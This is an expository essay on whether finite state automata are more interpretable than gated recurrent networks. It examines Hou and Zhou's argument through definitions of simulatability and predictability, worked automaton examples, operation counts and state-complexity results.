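# Is a finite state automaton more interpretable than a neural network? The case under simulatability and predictability

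## Finite automata, gated recurrent networks and the definitions of interpretability

A finite state automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, is in one of a fixed number of states. A gated recurrent network is a neural network that also reads a sequence one item at a time, but it carries a list of numbers from one item to the next. Engineers have long used automata to design and analyse computer systems. Recurrent networks are newer, and researchers have used them to recognise speech, translate text and classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

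A finite automaton and a gated recurrent network can both take in a string and return a yes or a no, so someone who needs this done may be able to choose between them, and one reason to prefer either is how well people can understand it. In *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, Hou and Zhou (2018) were concerned with uses where lives are at stake, such as running a nuclear power plant, and where people want the reason for a decision as well as a correct one. They trained several networks, built automata that imitate them, and judged the automata more interpretable because a person can simulate them.

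An automaton might be easier to understand than a neural network, but an automaton built to imitate a particular network might still do little to help anyone understand that network. Both claims depend on what "interpretable" means, and researchers have defined the word in several ways.

### The parts of an automaton

Hou and Zhou write an automaton as five parts, $M = \langle \Sigma, Q, S, F, \delta \rangle$. The alphabet $\Sigma$ is the set of possible input symbols, $Q$ is the finite set of states, $S$ is the state where every run begins, and $F$ is the subset of $Q$ containing the accepting states. The transition function $\delta$ gives the next state for each pair of a state and a symbol. Since $Q$ and $\Sigma$ are both finite, $\delta$ fits in a table with one row per state and one column per symbol.

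To run the machine on a string $s_1 s_2 \dots s_n$, start with $q_0 = S$ and apply

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, s_t)$$

once for each symbol. If the last state $q_n$ belongs to $F$, the automaton accepts the string; otherwise it rejects it. The set of all strings that an automaton accepts is its language. Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, describe the same procedure as a walk through a graph, in which the states are nodes and the transitions are arrows with symbols on them. An automaton is deterministic when each string has exactly one such walk. Other kinds exist, including probabilistic automata, which attach a probability to each arrow, but the comparison with networks concerns the deterministic kind.

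In one of Hou and Zhou's test problems, the task is to reject any string of zeros and ones, of any length, that contains three zeros in a row. Four states are enough, because the automaton only needs to track how many consecutive zeros it has just read, up to three. The states are A, B, C and D, where A is the starting state and A, B and C are accepting.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? | What has happened so far |
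|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | yes | no 000 yet; the last symbol was 1, or there is no symbol yet |
| B | C | A | yes | no 000 yet; the string ends in exactly one 0 |
| C | D | A | yes | no 000 yet; the string ends in exactly two 0s |
| D | D | D | no | 000 has appeared |

The transition function is the eight entries in the second and third columns. D is a trap state because both of its entries lead back to D, so once the machine has read three zeros, it rejects the string whatever follows. The right-hand column is a gloss for the human reader. It isn't one of the five parts, so the machine would run the same without it.

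Given the string 10010, the automaton starts in state A. The first symbol, 1, keeps it in A. The next two zeros move it to B and then to C, the 1 sends it back to A, and the final 0 moves it to B. B is an accepting state, so the automaton accepts the string. The run takes five lookups, one per symbol.

### The gated network

A recurrent network has the same outline. At step $t$ it combines the current input $x_t$ with the vector left over from the step before, its hidden state $h_{t-1}$, to get a new hidden state:

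$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

This rule has the same form as the automaton's, with $f$ in place of $\delta$. But $\delta$ is a table over a finite set, whereas $f$ is arithmetic on vectors, with weights learned in training. In the simplest recurrent network, $f$ multiplies the old state and the input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies tanh to each component of the result. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

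Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Over many steps of the sequence, this gradient tends to either shrink towards zero or grow very large. Gates address this problem. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, recomputed at each step, that multiplies another vector component by component to control how much of each component passes through.

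The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it, and Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Gated Unit for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give its update in four lines:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_r)$$

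$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W_h[r_t \odot h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_h)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end. Each $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and each $b$ is a vector of learned constants. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component.

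The reset gate, $r_t$, controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, which is the proposed new state. Where a component of $r_t$ is close to 0, that part of the old state has little effect on the candidate, which depends mainly on the current input. The update gate, $z_t$, sets the mixture of old state and candidate. Suppose a component of the old state is 0.8, its candidate value is −0.4 and its update gate is 0.25. The new value is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4), or 0.5. Each component has its own gate values, so one can stay nearly constant for many steps while another changes at every symbol.

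Cho and colleagues wrote the last line with $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ exchanged, so a high update gate preserves the old state in their version but overwrites it in the one above. The two forms are equivalent, since reversing the signs of $W_z$ and $b_z$ turns one into the other, but an "active" update gate has opposite meanings in them.

The minimal gated unit (MGU), which Zhou and colleagues proposed, makes a single gate do both jobs. It computes one vector $f_t$ and uses it in place of both $r_t$ and $z_t$. The older long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes the other way, with three gates and a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which it carries along beside $h_t$:

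$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell state appears in $h_t$.

Each gate has its own matrix and constants, and so does the candidate, so an MGU has two sets of parameters, a GRU three and an LSTM four. In a single layer with a ten-component hidden state and one input number per step, each set holds 120 numbers (a ten-by-eleven matrix and ten constants). The MGU then has 240 parameters, the GRU 360 and the LSTM 480. Hou and Zhou's networks had ten components in the hidden state and three hidden layers.

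A classifier is the network's counterpart to the set of accepting states. After the last symbol, it uses another small calculation with learned weights to turn the hidden state into a yes or a no.

### Three definitions

The definition closest to Hou and Zhou's argument is simulatability, from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton considers a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can hold all of it in mind at once. By this standard, a person given the input and the model's parameters should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a "reasonable" time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits allow it to vary by only a few orders of magnitude.

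Lipton also noted that the definition contains two measures, the total size of the model and the computation needed for one prediction, and that a model can be large but need little computation for each prediction. His example is the decision tree, which reaches its answer through a branching series of questions. A balanced tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions before any answer contains 1,023 questions in all, which is too many to keep in mind, but a person using it has to answer only ten. We can call the measure by size *whole-model simulatability* and the measure by computation *step-by-step simulatability*. For an automaton, the first depends on the number of states or table entries and the second on the number of lookups. For a network, the first depends on the number of parameters and the second on the amount of arithmetic.

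Besides simulatability, Lipton lists decomposability and algorithmic transparency as forms of transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, for instance by proving that it will converge to a unique solution. A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, because a person could carry out every step of a calculation without knowing what any of the quantities stand for.

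*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposes that a method is interpretable if the people using it can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Hou and Zhou credit this paper but word the definition differently, describing interpretability as "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". Christoph Molnar's online textbook has the same sentence, with the same credit, in its chapter *Interpretability*.

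The difference matters because a person can be consistent and wrong, and the later wording drops efficiency altogether. The original also concerned a method for summarising a large collection of images, not a trained classifier. Kim and colleagues' method picked out typical and odd examples, and they wanted to know whether these helped people assign a new image to the right group. A page of their paper, reproduced in Jitkrittum's (2017) journal club slides, describes a pilot that measured four participants' accuracy and time. People were most accurate, at 87.5%, when they saw typical and odd examples together. They were fastest with typical examples alone, at about 1.04 minutes a question against 1.37, but got only 75% right. Four participants are too few to establish which display is better, but the results show why Kim and colleagues wanted both measures, since the fastest display need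 not be the most accurate.

For a model that reads sequences, the main useful idea in these definitions is *predictability*, the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result by whatever means. "Consistently" has to include correctly, because otherwise someone who always made the same wrong prediction would meet the definition. "By whatever means" distinguishes predictability from simulatability, because the person doesn't have to work through the model's computation. Someone who knows that the four-state automaton rejects strings with three zeros in a row can look at a string and give the answer without using the transition table. Similarly, someone who knows that a network learned the same task can make a good guess at its answers without doing its arithmetic, but will be wrong wherever the network is wrong about the task.

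The remaining definition comes from Miller (2017), who in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* takes interpretability to be "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and credits the idea to Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. On the account of causation that Miller treats as basic, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. He adds that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative, which he calls the foil.

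The question "Why did the automaton reject 10001?" usually means "Why did it reject the string rather than accept it?", and a decent answer is that the second, third and fourth symbols are all zeros. The list of states the machine passed through, A, A, B, C, D, D, also accurately describes how it reached that result. Miller would call the list causal attribution but not necessarily an explanation, because an explanation picks out the few causes that matter to the person asking. He also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives grounds for thinking a decision good and may have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

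### Turning the definitions into tests

All three definitions mention a person, but none includes a procedure for finding out what that person can do. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much of the field had relied on a sense that you will know interpretability when you see it. They suggested experiments instead, two of which suit automata and networks equally well.

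In *forward simulation*, the participant receives an input and either the model or some explanation of it, and must state the model's output. The correct answer is the model's output, even when that output is wrong. If a network trained on the three-zeros task wrongly accepts 10001, the correct answer is "accept". Forward simulation measures simulatability when the participant has the transition table or the weights and time to work through them, and predictability when the participant has only a record of the model's earlier answers.

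The scores should be compared with a baseline. Of the 32 binary strings of length five, 24 contain no run of three zeros, so a participant who understands nothing but always answers "accept" will score 75% on the full set.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees an input and the model's output and has to say what would need to change for the output to be different. In a common variant, the experimenter supplies the change and asks for the new output. For example, the automaton accepts 10010, and the participant might be asked which single symbol to change to make it reject the string. Either the first or the fourth is correct, since turning either 1 into a 0 produces three zeros in a row. This task is closer than forward simulation to Miller's definition, because the participant has to identify what the decision depended on. The match is imperfect,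 though, because a patient participant with the table could find both answers by trying all five alterations, without understanding the rule.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe evaluation without human participants, in which a researcher measures a formal property of the model as a stand-in for how well people understand it. The number of states in an automaton is one such measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend these measures mainly where experiments with people have already shown that they track understanding. They expect the results of such experiments to vary with how much time participants have and how much they already know, so a score for an automaton or a network is specific to the people tested and the time limit they were given.

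## The argument that an automaton is interpretable by definition

Hou and Zhou reach their verdict on automata in the introduction to their paper, before any experiment. They describe what a person has to do to run each kind of model, compare this with the definitions of interpretability, and conclude that the automaton qualifies. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Gated networks are opaque for three reasons. They apply the same unit again and again, they contain gates whose function nobody fully understands, and they work by non-linear arithmetic on vectors.
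2. An automaton also takes in a sequence item by item and moves from state to state, but a person who has the input and the transition table (or a diagram) can follow every transition in reasonable time.
3. A model that a person can follow in this way is simulatable in Lipton's sense.
4. The three definitions are consistent with one another. Anyone who can simulate a model, or consistently predict its result, can understand the cause of its decision and trust it.
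5. So an automaton is an interpretable model.

Recurrence seems a weak reason to call the network less interpretable than an automaton. Hou and Zhou think people find it hard to follow one unit that processes every input in turn, but an automaton also uses one table for every symbol, and they give this similarity as their reason for considering automata. Gates are a better explanation, since they add parameters and nobody had settled how many gates a network needs. But a simple recurrent network has no gates and is hardly easier to read, so gates can only worsen an existing problem.

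That leaves the arithmetic, which Hou and Zhou object to because a vector of numbers has no concrete meaning for a reader. In Lipton's terms, this is a lack of decomposability, not of simulatability, and automata can lack decomposability too. Even the four-state automaton for the three-zeros task needed a note beside its table explaining what each state meant.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Hou and Zhou say that an automaton is *easier* to simulate than a network, and then that it *is* interpretable, without mentioning its size. They treat simulation as necessary for interpretability as well as sufficient, since they set aside two other models, one of them a recurrent network with interpretable weights, because a person still can't simulate them running. So the argument depends almost entirely on what simulation is and what follows from it.

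### Simulating a model without knowing what it decides

The three definitions are "consistent" in the sense that one model can meet them all, as the four-state automaton does. But Hou and Zhou need the stronger claim that a person who can simulate or predict a model thereby understands why it decides as it does, and counterexamples to that are easy to invent.

Suppose a clerk has a printed table of an automaton's 10,000 numbered states, with one column giving the next state for a 0 and another for a 1. To classify a string of twenty symbols, he starts at state 1, looks up each symbol in turn, and answers "yes" if the last state is on a list of accepting states and "no" otherwise. At ten seconds a lookup, this takes a little over three minutes, and he never makes a mistake. By the standard of step-by-step simulatability, he simulates the automaton perfectly. But he has no idea what the answers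 are for or what the accepted strings have in common, and if someone asks why a string got a "no" rather than a "yes", he can only list state numbers.

The rule behind the table can be simple. Suppose we make 2,500 copies of each state in the four-state automaton, shuffle the numbering, and let each arrow lead to any copy of its original target. The resulting machine has 10,000 states and still rejects exactly those strings that contain three zeros in a row, but the clerk could use it for years without noticing that rule.

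In Hou and Zhou's defence, the clerk can find causes by changing one symbol in a rejected string, running the table again, and seeing whether the answer changes. Doing this for all twenty symbols takes 400 lookups, a little over an hour. If the string contains a single run of exactly three zeros, he will find that the answer depends on those three symbols, which is a cause in the sense that Miller treats as basic. But if the string contains six zeros in a row, no single change removes every run of three, so no symbol will seem to matter. He would then have to try all 190 pairs of changes, which would take more than ten hours, to find what a person who knows the rule can see at a glance.

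Another defence is to tighten the meaning of "simulate". The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) requires that a person can think about a simulatable model as a whole, and it counts every simulatable model as decomposable too. By that standard the clerk isn't simulating the automaton, so premise 4 looks much more plausible. But premise 2 then fails for the clerk's automaton, because nobody can think about 10,000 unlabelled states as a whole. The stricter meaning brings some understanding but covers only small automata, whereas merely following the steps is possible for a great many automata but doesn't bring understanding.

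### Predicting a model without simulating it

The other half of premise 4 is that prediction implies understanding. Consider an automaton that rejects exactly those strings that contain ten zeros in a row. It rejects 6,144 of the 1,048,576 binary strings of length twenty, or about 0.6%. A person who has never seen its transition table and always answers "accept" will be right for 99.4% of these strings. That is consistent prediction by most standards, yet this person couldn't carry out one step of the automaton's run or explain any rejection.

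We could refuse to give credit for any accuracy that a constant guess would achieve. This rules out the ten-zeros case but not others like it. Suppose a network sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and someone predicts its answers by reading each review and judging whether the critic liked the film. If the network is accurate, she will match it most of the time and easily beat a constant guess. But her success comes from understanding film reviews, and the network might be relying on a handful of words that she never noticed.

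Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) formalise the same view of prediction in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They compare two routes from input to answer. In the first, the model computes its output and we translate it into the user's terms. In the second, we translate the input first, and the user applies their own mental picture of the model to it. If both routes give the same answer for every input, the user can predict the model. Barbiero and colleagues group the definitions of Kim, Miller, and Biran and Cotton under this condition, so they partly agree with Hou and Zhou. But they conclude that being able to predict a model is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability, partly because a user can get every output right without understanding the model's internal behaviour.

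They therefore add further conditions, including that the model's variables should match the user's own concepts and that the model should come from a class the user can reason about. State C of the four-state automaton, which means "the string ends in exactly two zeros", meets the first condition, but state 4,817 in the clerk's table doesn't, even though the two automata might accept the same strings.

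### Two models that always give the same answer

Suppose now that an automaton and a network give the same output on every possible input, and that a person sees only inputs and outputs. The person guesses the answer to a new input $x$ from a record $R$ of past answers. Both $R$ and the correct answer for $x$ are the same whichever model produced them, so the person makes the same guess and must score equally well on both. The models' states, gates and vectors can't affect the score because the person never sees them.

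Nobody could establish such agreement by trying inputs one at a time. Even the ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white images in Barbiero and colleagues' example allow $2^{100}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{30}$. But a matching automaton always exists for a recurrent network on a real computer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) explains that if each of the $D$ numbers in the hidden state takes up $k$ bits, the hidden state has at most $2^{kD}$ possible values, and an automaton with one state for each value can represent the network. With ten 32-bit numbers, this automaton has $2^{320}$ states, so no one could print the table, but it is still exactly as predictable from its answers as the network is.

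So if predictability favours the automaton, the advantage has to come from the description the person has. A small table may well be a better description than a page of weights. But a sentence such as "it rejects anything with three zeros in a row" is also a description, and it works just as well for a network that has learned the task perfectly. A person's ability to predict the output depends on the input-output rule and how it is presented, so the kind of machine matters only if it makes a better presentation possible.

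The philosopher Tim Räz makes a similar point about decision trees in *ML interpretability* (2024). He sets out to examine how well people understand the function that a trained model computes, and considers the model's inner workings only where they help with this. Yet he says people find decision trees easy to understand largely because of how a tree looks on the page. The drawing gives a simple description of each region of inputs that receives the same prediction. An arbitrary division of the inputs might have no such description.

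### Lipton's objection and the reply from size

Lipton complained in 2016 that many papers declare their models interpretable without arguing for it. He denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and argued that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network.

Lipton doesn't mention automata, but a transition table is a list of rules of the form "in state B, on reading 0, go to C". The clerk's table has 20,000 of them, while a ten-component minimal gated unit has only 240 parameters, so the network is much the smaller model. But each step of the network uses all 240 parameters, while each step of the table uses one entry, so the network isn't necessarily easier to run. His objection is therefore sound when simulatability is measured by the model's size, and much weaker when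 it is measured by the computation needed to run the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree with him about size. They exclude simple rule systems from the simulatable models once there are too many rules, and include the perceptron, a neural network with a single unit.

Hou and Zhou's argument also has an implausible consequence. If all automata are interpretable by definition, then so is the one with $2^{320}$ states, and every recurrent network on a real computer has an interpretable equivalent that no one could write down.

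The best defence of Hou and Zhou is that their claim covers only automata that a person can read. They do draw simplified graphs of their own automata, which they say people can easily simulate. Philosophers who write about decision trees make the same restriction. Räz notes that a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite set of data perfectly, so he calls only small trees interpretable. The same reasoning applies to automata, because for any finite list of strings, even a random one, some automaton accepts exactly that list. Räz also sees no need to say where "small" ends, because if understanding comes in degrees, it is enough that a tree becomes less interpretable as it grows.

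I think this reply succeeds, but it changes the argument. The claim is now that automata of readable size are interpretable, which doesn't follow from the definition of an automaton. It depends on how large an automaton has to be for a given task and on how much people can read.

A forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, proposes a stricter test of whether a model is small enough to read. A person studies the model for a few hours, then has to run it with only a pen and blank paper. Almost anyone could do this with the four-state automaton. The clerk would fail without his table, and most people would fail with a neural network unless it had few enough weights to memorise. A commenter objects that a large decision tree would also fail. The commenter would accept calling both large trees and neural networks uninterpretable, but not adopting the test while still calling decision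 trees interpretable as a class.

How much a person can simulate also depends on the tools we allow. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises this objection to definitions based on a user's ability to reproduce a model's results. If the user may not use instruments, most of modern science isn't interpretable, because it depends on them. If any instrument is allowed, a person with a laptop can reproduce the network's answer at once. Hou and Zhou allow the person a table or a diagram, and their comparison only works if we rule out a computer. That limit is sensible, but it isn't part of the definition.

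### Does following a procedure amount to understanding it?

Premise 4 assumes that a person who can follow a procedure understands it. The philosophy of computer simulation offers some support for this. Paul Humphreys calls a simulation opaque when it has too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time, and Beisbart and Räz apply his idea to deep neural networks in their review of the philosophical literature, *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022). This is close to Hou and Zhou's contrast between the two kinds of model. But Humphreys identifies an obstacle to understanding, and a person may still fail to understand a procedure short enough to follow.

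The clerk resembles the person in John Searle's Chinese room, who knows no Chinese but follows a program's instructions for handling Chinese text. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle writes that he could run such a program himself "without understanding a word of Chinese". Some of his opponents answer with the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands and the person is only one part of it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, this reply grants that the person does not understand, so the two sides agree on the only point that matters for the clerk.

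The parallel isn't exact, because Searle asks whether the person understands Chinese, and Hou and Zhou ask whether the person understands the model. One could argue that the clerk understands his automaton very well, since he can say what it will do next from any state, and that he is ignorant only of the rule it carries out. That seems fair, but it means he knows how the machine runs, one step at a time, while Hou and Zhou promised an understanding of why it decides as it does.

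Henk de Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations", a criterion quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. By this criterion, someone understands the four-state machine if they can see that state D is a trap and that a string with three zeros near the beginning will therefore be rejected, whatever comes later. The clerk, who can only simulate the machine by exact calculation, doesn't meet the criterion. But the reviewer points out that it is only a sufficient condition, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that the clerk lacks understanding. De Regt's view also makes intelligibility relative to people and periods. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) holds that which theories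 are intelligible depends on context and can change over time, and if that is right, nothing is intelligible by definition.

Under other proposals, the clerk counts as understanding more. Räz cites Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, for whom grasping a representation means being able to reason about it, manipulate it or use it to work out what would happen if things were different. The clerk can do some of this, slowly, by altering strings and running them again. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, divide understanding into six groups of abilities: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. They report that, for the philosopher Alison Hills, the signs of understanding why something is so include following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar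 cases. The clerk can predict every output but can't explain any of them, and he wouldn't know how to alter the table so that it rejected four zeros instead of three. Which of these abilities matters depends on the person's purpose. In Speith and colleagues' example of a hiring system, a rejected applicant wants to understand one result, while a developer needs to know how the code produces results in general.

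The clerk might do better on an older view in the philosophy of science, which regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of having an explanation. A complete list of the states and symbols in a run is arguably an explanation of its result, and a complete printout of a network's calculations explains the network's result in the same way. Beisbart and Räz discuss an argument to this effect by Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that several standard accounts of explanation already apply to a deep network's outputs because the network is a causal system, but that the explanations are too complex to understand. Beisbart and Räz doubt that explaining a network is this easy. Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, the older view doesn't help Hou and Zhou, because it applies equally to the network and the automaton.

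Feeling that one understands a system is also an unreliable sign of understanding it. In the simulation tests of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people's ratings of how good an explanation was did not predict how much it helped them work out a model's output. People may therefore like a neat diagram of an automaton even if it does little to help them predict what the automaton will do.

### What recent papers mean by "simulatable"

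Researchers still call whole families of models simulatable, but the more careful ones now also limit the models' size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen methods on 216 tabular datasets and labels each method with one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. It counts decision trees as simulatable, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. To keep these models simulatable as wholes, it caps the size of the formulas and limits its standard trees to a depth of six, which allows up to 63 questions per tree.

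Billa and colleagues didn't check with people whether 63 questions is few enough. They say they made no attempt to quantify interpretability because no measure of it is generally accepted. They also mention an earlier comparison whose criteria ranked decision trees low, and they call that result counter-intuitive. It may be, but their reaction shows how much the label "interpretable" still depends on intuition. If a low score for trees is always blamed on the measure, then we are assuming that trees are interpretable.

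"Simulatability" has also come to mean predicting a model's output rather than carrying out its calculation. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) uses the term for how easily a person can predict a model's output on new inputs from its previous outputs. This is pure predictability, since the person sees nothing of the model itself. Hou and Zhou's argument does not work under this definition, because an automaton and a network that always give the same output are equally simulatable.

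Researchers who study explanations of language models use "simulatability" for something in between. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Studies with human participants are hard to run on a large scale, so recent research often uses language models instead. The paper warns that these substitutes can bypass the explanations, so, as in the film-review example, a good prediction need not depend on the description that came with the model.

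*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) guards against part of this problem with a baseline. It trains one copy of the model's architecture to imitate the model with explanations and another without them, and takes the difference between their accuracies as the simulatability score. On the automaton that rejects only ten zeros in a row, both copies could score 99.4% by always answering "accept", so the difference would be zero. The score is therefore a better measure than raw accuracy, but it doesn't involve a person stepping through the model. The case for using it depends on earlier findings that such scores tend to rise and fall with people's judgements of how useful an explanation is.

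*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates two kinds of claim that Hou and Zhou's argument conflates. The first is that a model has some formal property, such as a finite table of transitions, which can be checked mathematically without a user study. The second is that a person can correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, or intervene in it, which a user study could refute. Premise 2, that a person can follow an automaton's transitions in reasonable time, is a claim of the second kind.

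## What theory says about the size of an automaton and the work of running it

Whether a person can follow an automaton in reasonable time depends partly on how much there is to follow, which we can calculate without recruiting participants. Adding states affects Lipton's two measures very differently. An automaton with $m$ states and $k$ possible symbols has a table of $m \times k$ entries, so whole-model simulatability gets worse with each added state. Running it on a string of $n$ symbols takes $n$ lookups however many states it has, so step-by-step simulatability barely changes.

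The work of each step grows a little with the size of the table, because a person has to find the right row and larger tables need longer row names. Ten thousand states need names of up to five digits. The automaton with $2^{320}$ states from the previous section would need names of up to 97 digits, and its user would have to read one correctly at every step.

### Lookups and multiplications

A four-state automaton can reject strings with three zeros in a row. It needs 20 lookups in a table of eight entries to process a string of 20 symbols.

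The GRU that Hou and Zhou trained for this task had three layers of ten units. Suppose it reads each symbol as one number. In the first layer, each of the three weight matrices multiplies a vector of eleven numbers (ten from the old hidden state and one from the input) to produce ten numbers, which takes 110 multiplications. The three matrices together take 330, and the three component-by-component products in the GRU's equations add ten each, for a total of 360. The second and third layers each receive ten numbers from the layer below instead of one, so their matrices take 200 multiplications apiece and each layer needs 630. For the whole string, the count is

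$$20 \times (360 + 630 + 630) = 20 \times 1{,}620 = 32{,}400.$$

The GRU also needs nearly as many additions as multiplications, 1,800 evaluations of $\sigma$ or tanh, and a final calculation by the classifier. Skipping the multiplications by an input of 0 or 1 saves only 600 of them. At the clerk's pace of ten seconds an operation, the multiplications alone would take 90 hours, and multiplying two long decimals would probably take longer than ten seconds.

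The same count for the other networks that Hou and Zhou trained, with the same three layers of ten units, comes out as follows.

| Network | Gates | Multiplications per symbol | For 20 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0 | 510 | 10,200 |
| MGU | 1 | 1,110 | 22,200 |
| GRU | 2 | 1,620 | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 3 | 2,130 | 42,600 |

Gates account for a good part of the work, but a network without any still needs 10,200 multiplications.

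Much of the gap comes from the size of these particular networks, though. A recurrent network with three units can do the same task. Let $u_t$ be 1 when the current symbol is a zero and 0 otherwise, start all three units at 0, and update them by

$$p_t = u_t, \qquad q_t = p_{t-1}, \qquad d_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 3d_{t-1} + u_t + p_{t-1} + q_{t-1} \ge 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

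The units $p$ and $q$ record whether the last two symbols were zeros. The unit $d$ switches on at the third zero in a row and stays on, like the automaton's trap state. The network rejects the string if $d$ is 1 at the end. A person could run this network with a pencil almost as fast as the automaton. Hou and Zhou's GRU is hard to run because training spread the task over thirty units and 1,620 parameters, whereas the three-unit network was designed by someone who already knew the rule.

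### A short rule that needs a million states

A simple rule can also require a large automaton. Any deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the strings whose $n$-th symbol from the end is 1 needs at least $2^n$ states.

There are $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$. If the automaton has fewer states than that, two different strings $u$ and $v$ must leave it in the same state. They differ at some position $i$, where, say, $u$ has a 1 and $v$ has a 0. If we add $i-1$ zeros to the end of both, position $i$ becomes the $n$-th from the end, so the automaton should accept the first string and reject the second. But it was in the same state after $u$ and $v$ and has read the same symbols since, so it must give both the same answer, which is a contradiction.

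For example, with $n = 3$, the strings 111 and 101 differ at the second position. Appending a zero to each gives 1110 and 1010, and only 1110 has a 1 in third place from the end.

The argument is a case of a general principle due to Myhill and Nerode, set out in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020). Two strings belong to the same group if, whatever we add to the end of both, the rule accepts both results or rejects both. If the number of groups is finite, it equals the number of states in the *minimal automaton*, the smallest deterministic automaton for that rule. The rule for three zeros in a row has four groups. The rule for the $n$-th symbol from the end has $2^n$, since an automaton with one state for each possible content of the last $n$ places is also large enough.

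For $n = 20$, the minimal automaton has 1,048,576 states and 2,097,152 table entries. At fifty rows per page, the table would fill about 21,000 pages. Running the automaton on a 20-symbol string still takes 20 lookups, so by the step-by-step measure it is as simulatable as the four-state automaton.

A recurrent network needs only 20 units for this rule. The first unit copies the current symbol, and each of the others copies the value that the unit before it held one step earlier, so the last unit always holds the twentieth symbol from the end. A person who knows the rule can count back twenty places without using either machine.

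Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, use the same family of rules to dispute that automata are inherently interpretable. They point out that a single symbol explains each answer, while the automaton doubles in size each time $n$ goes up by one.

In the automaton's defence, the number of states explodes because it reads the string from left to right. An automaton that read the string backwards would only have to count to twenty and check one symbol, which it could do with 22 states. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several arrows for the same state and symbol and accepts if any path ends in an accepting state, could do the same reading forwards with 21. The size of the minimal automaton therefore measures how many situations a reader must distinguish while moving through the string in one direction,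 and is a poor guide to how hard the rule is for someone who has the whole string on paper.

### How few neurons can encode an automaton

The 20-unit network replaces about a million states, so its number of units is the logarithm of the number of states. Not every automaton can be shrunk this much. Alon, Dewdney and Ott proved in *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets* (1991) that some automata with $m$ states need at least on the order of $(m \log m)^{1/3}$ neurons, and that on the order of $m^{3/4}$ neurons are enough for any automaton with $m$ states.

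A counting argument gives the lower bound. The table of a two-symbol automaton with $m$ states has $2m$ entries with $m$ possible values each, so specifying an arbitrary automaton takes on the order of $m \log m$ bits, even ignoring the names of the states. A neuron that switches on when a weighted sum of $k$ inputs passes a threshold can compute at most about $2^{k^2}$ different functions, so networks of $k$ such neurons can have at most about $2^{k^3}$ different behaviours. For these networks to cover every $m$-state automaton, $k^3$ must be at least of order $m \log m$.

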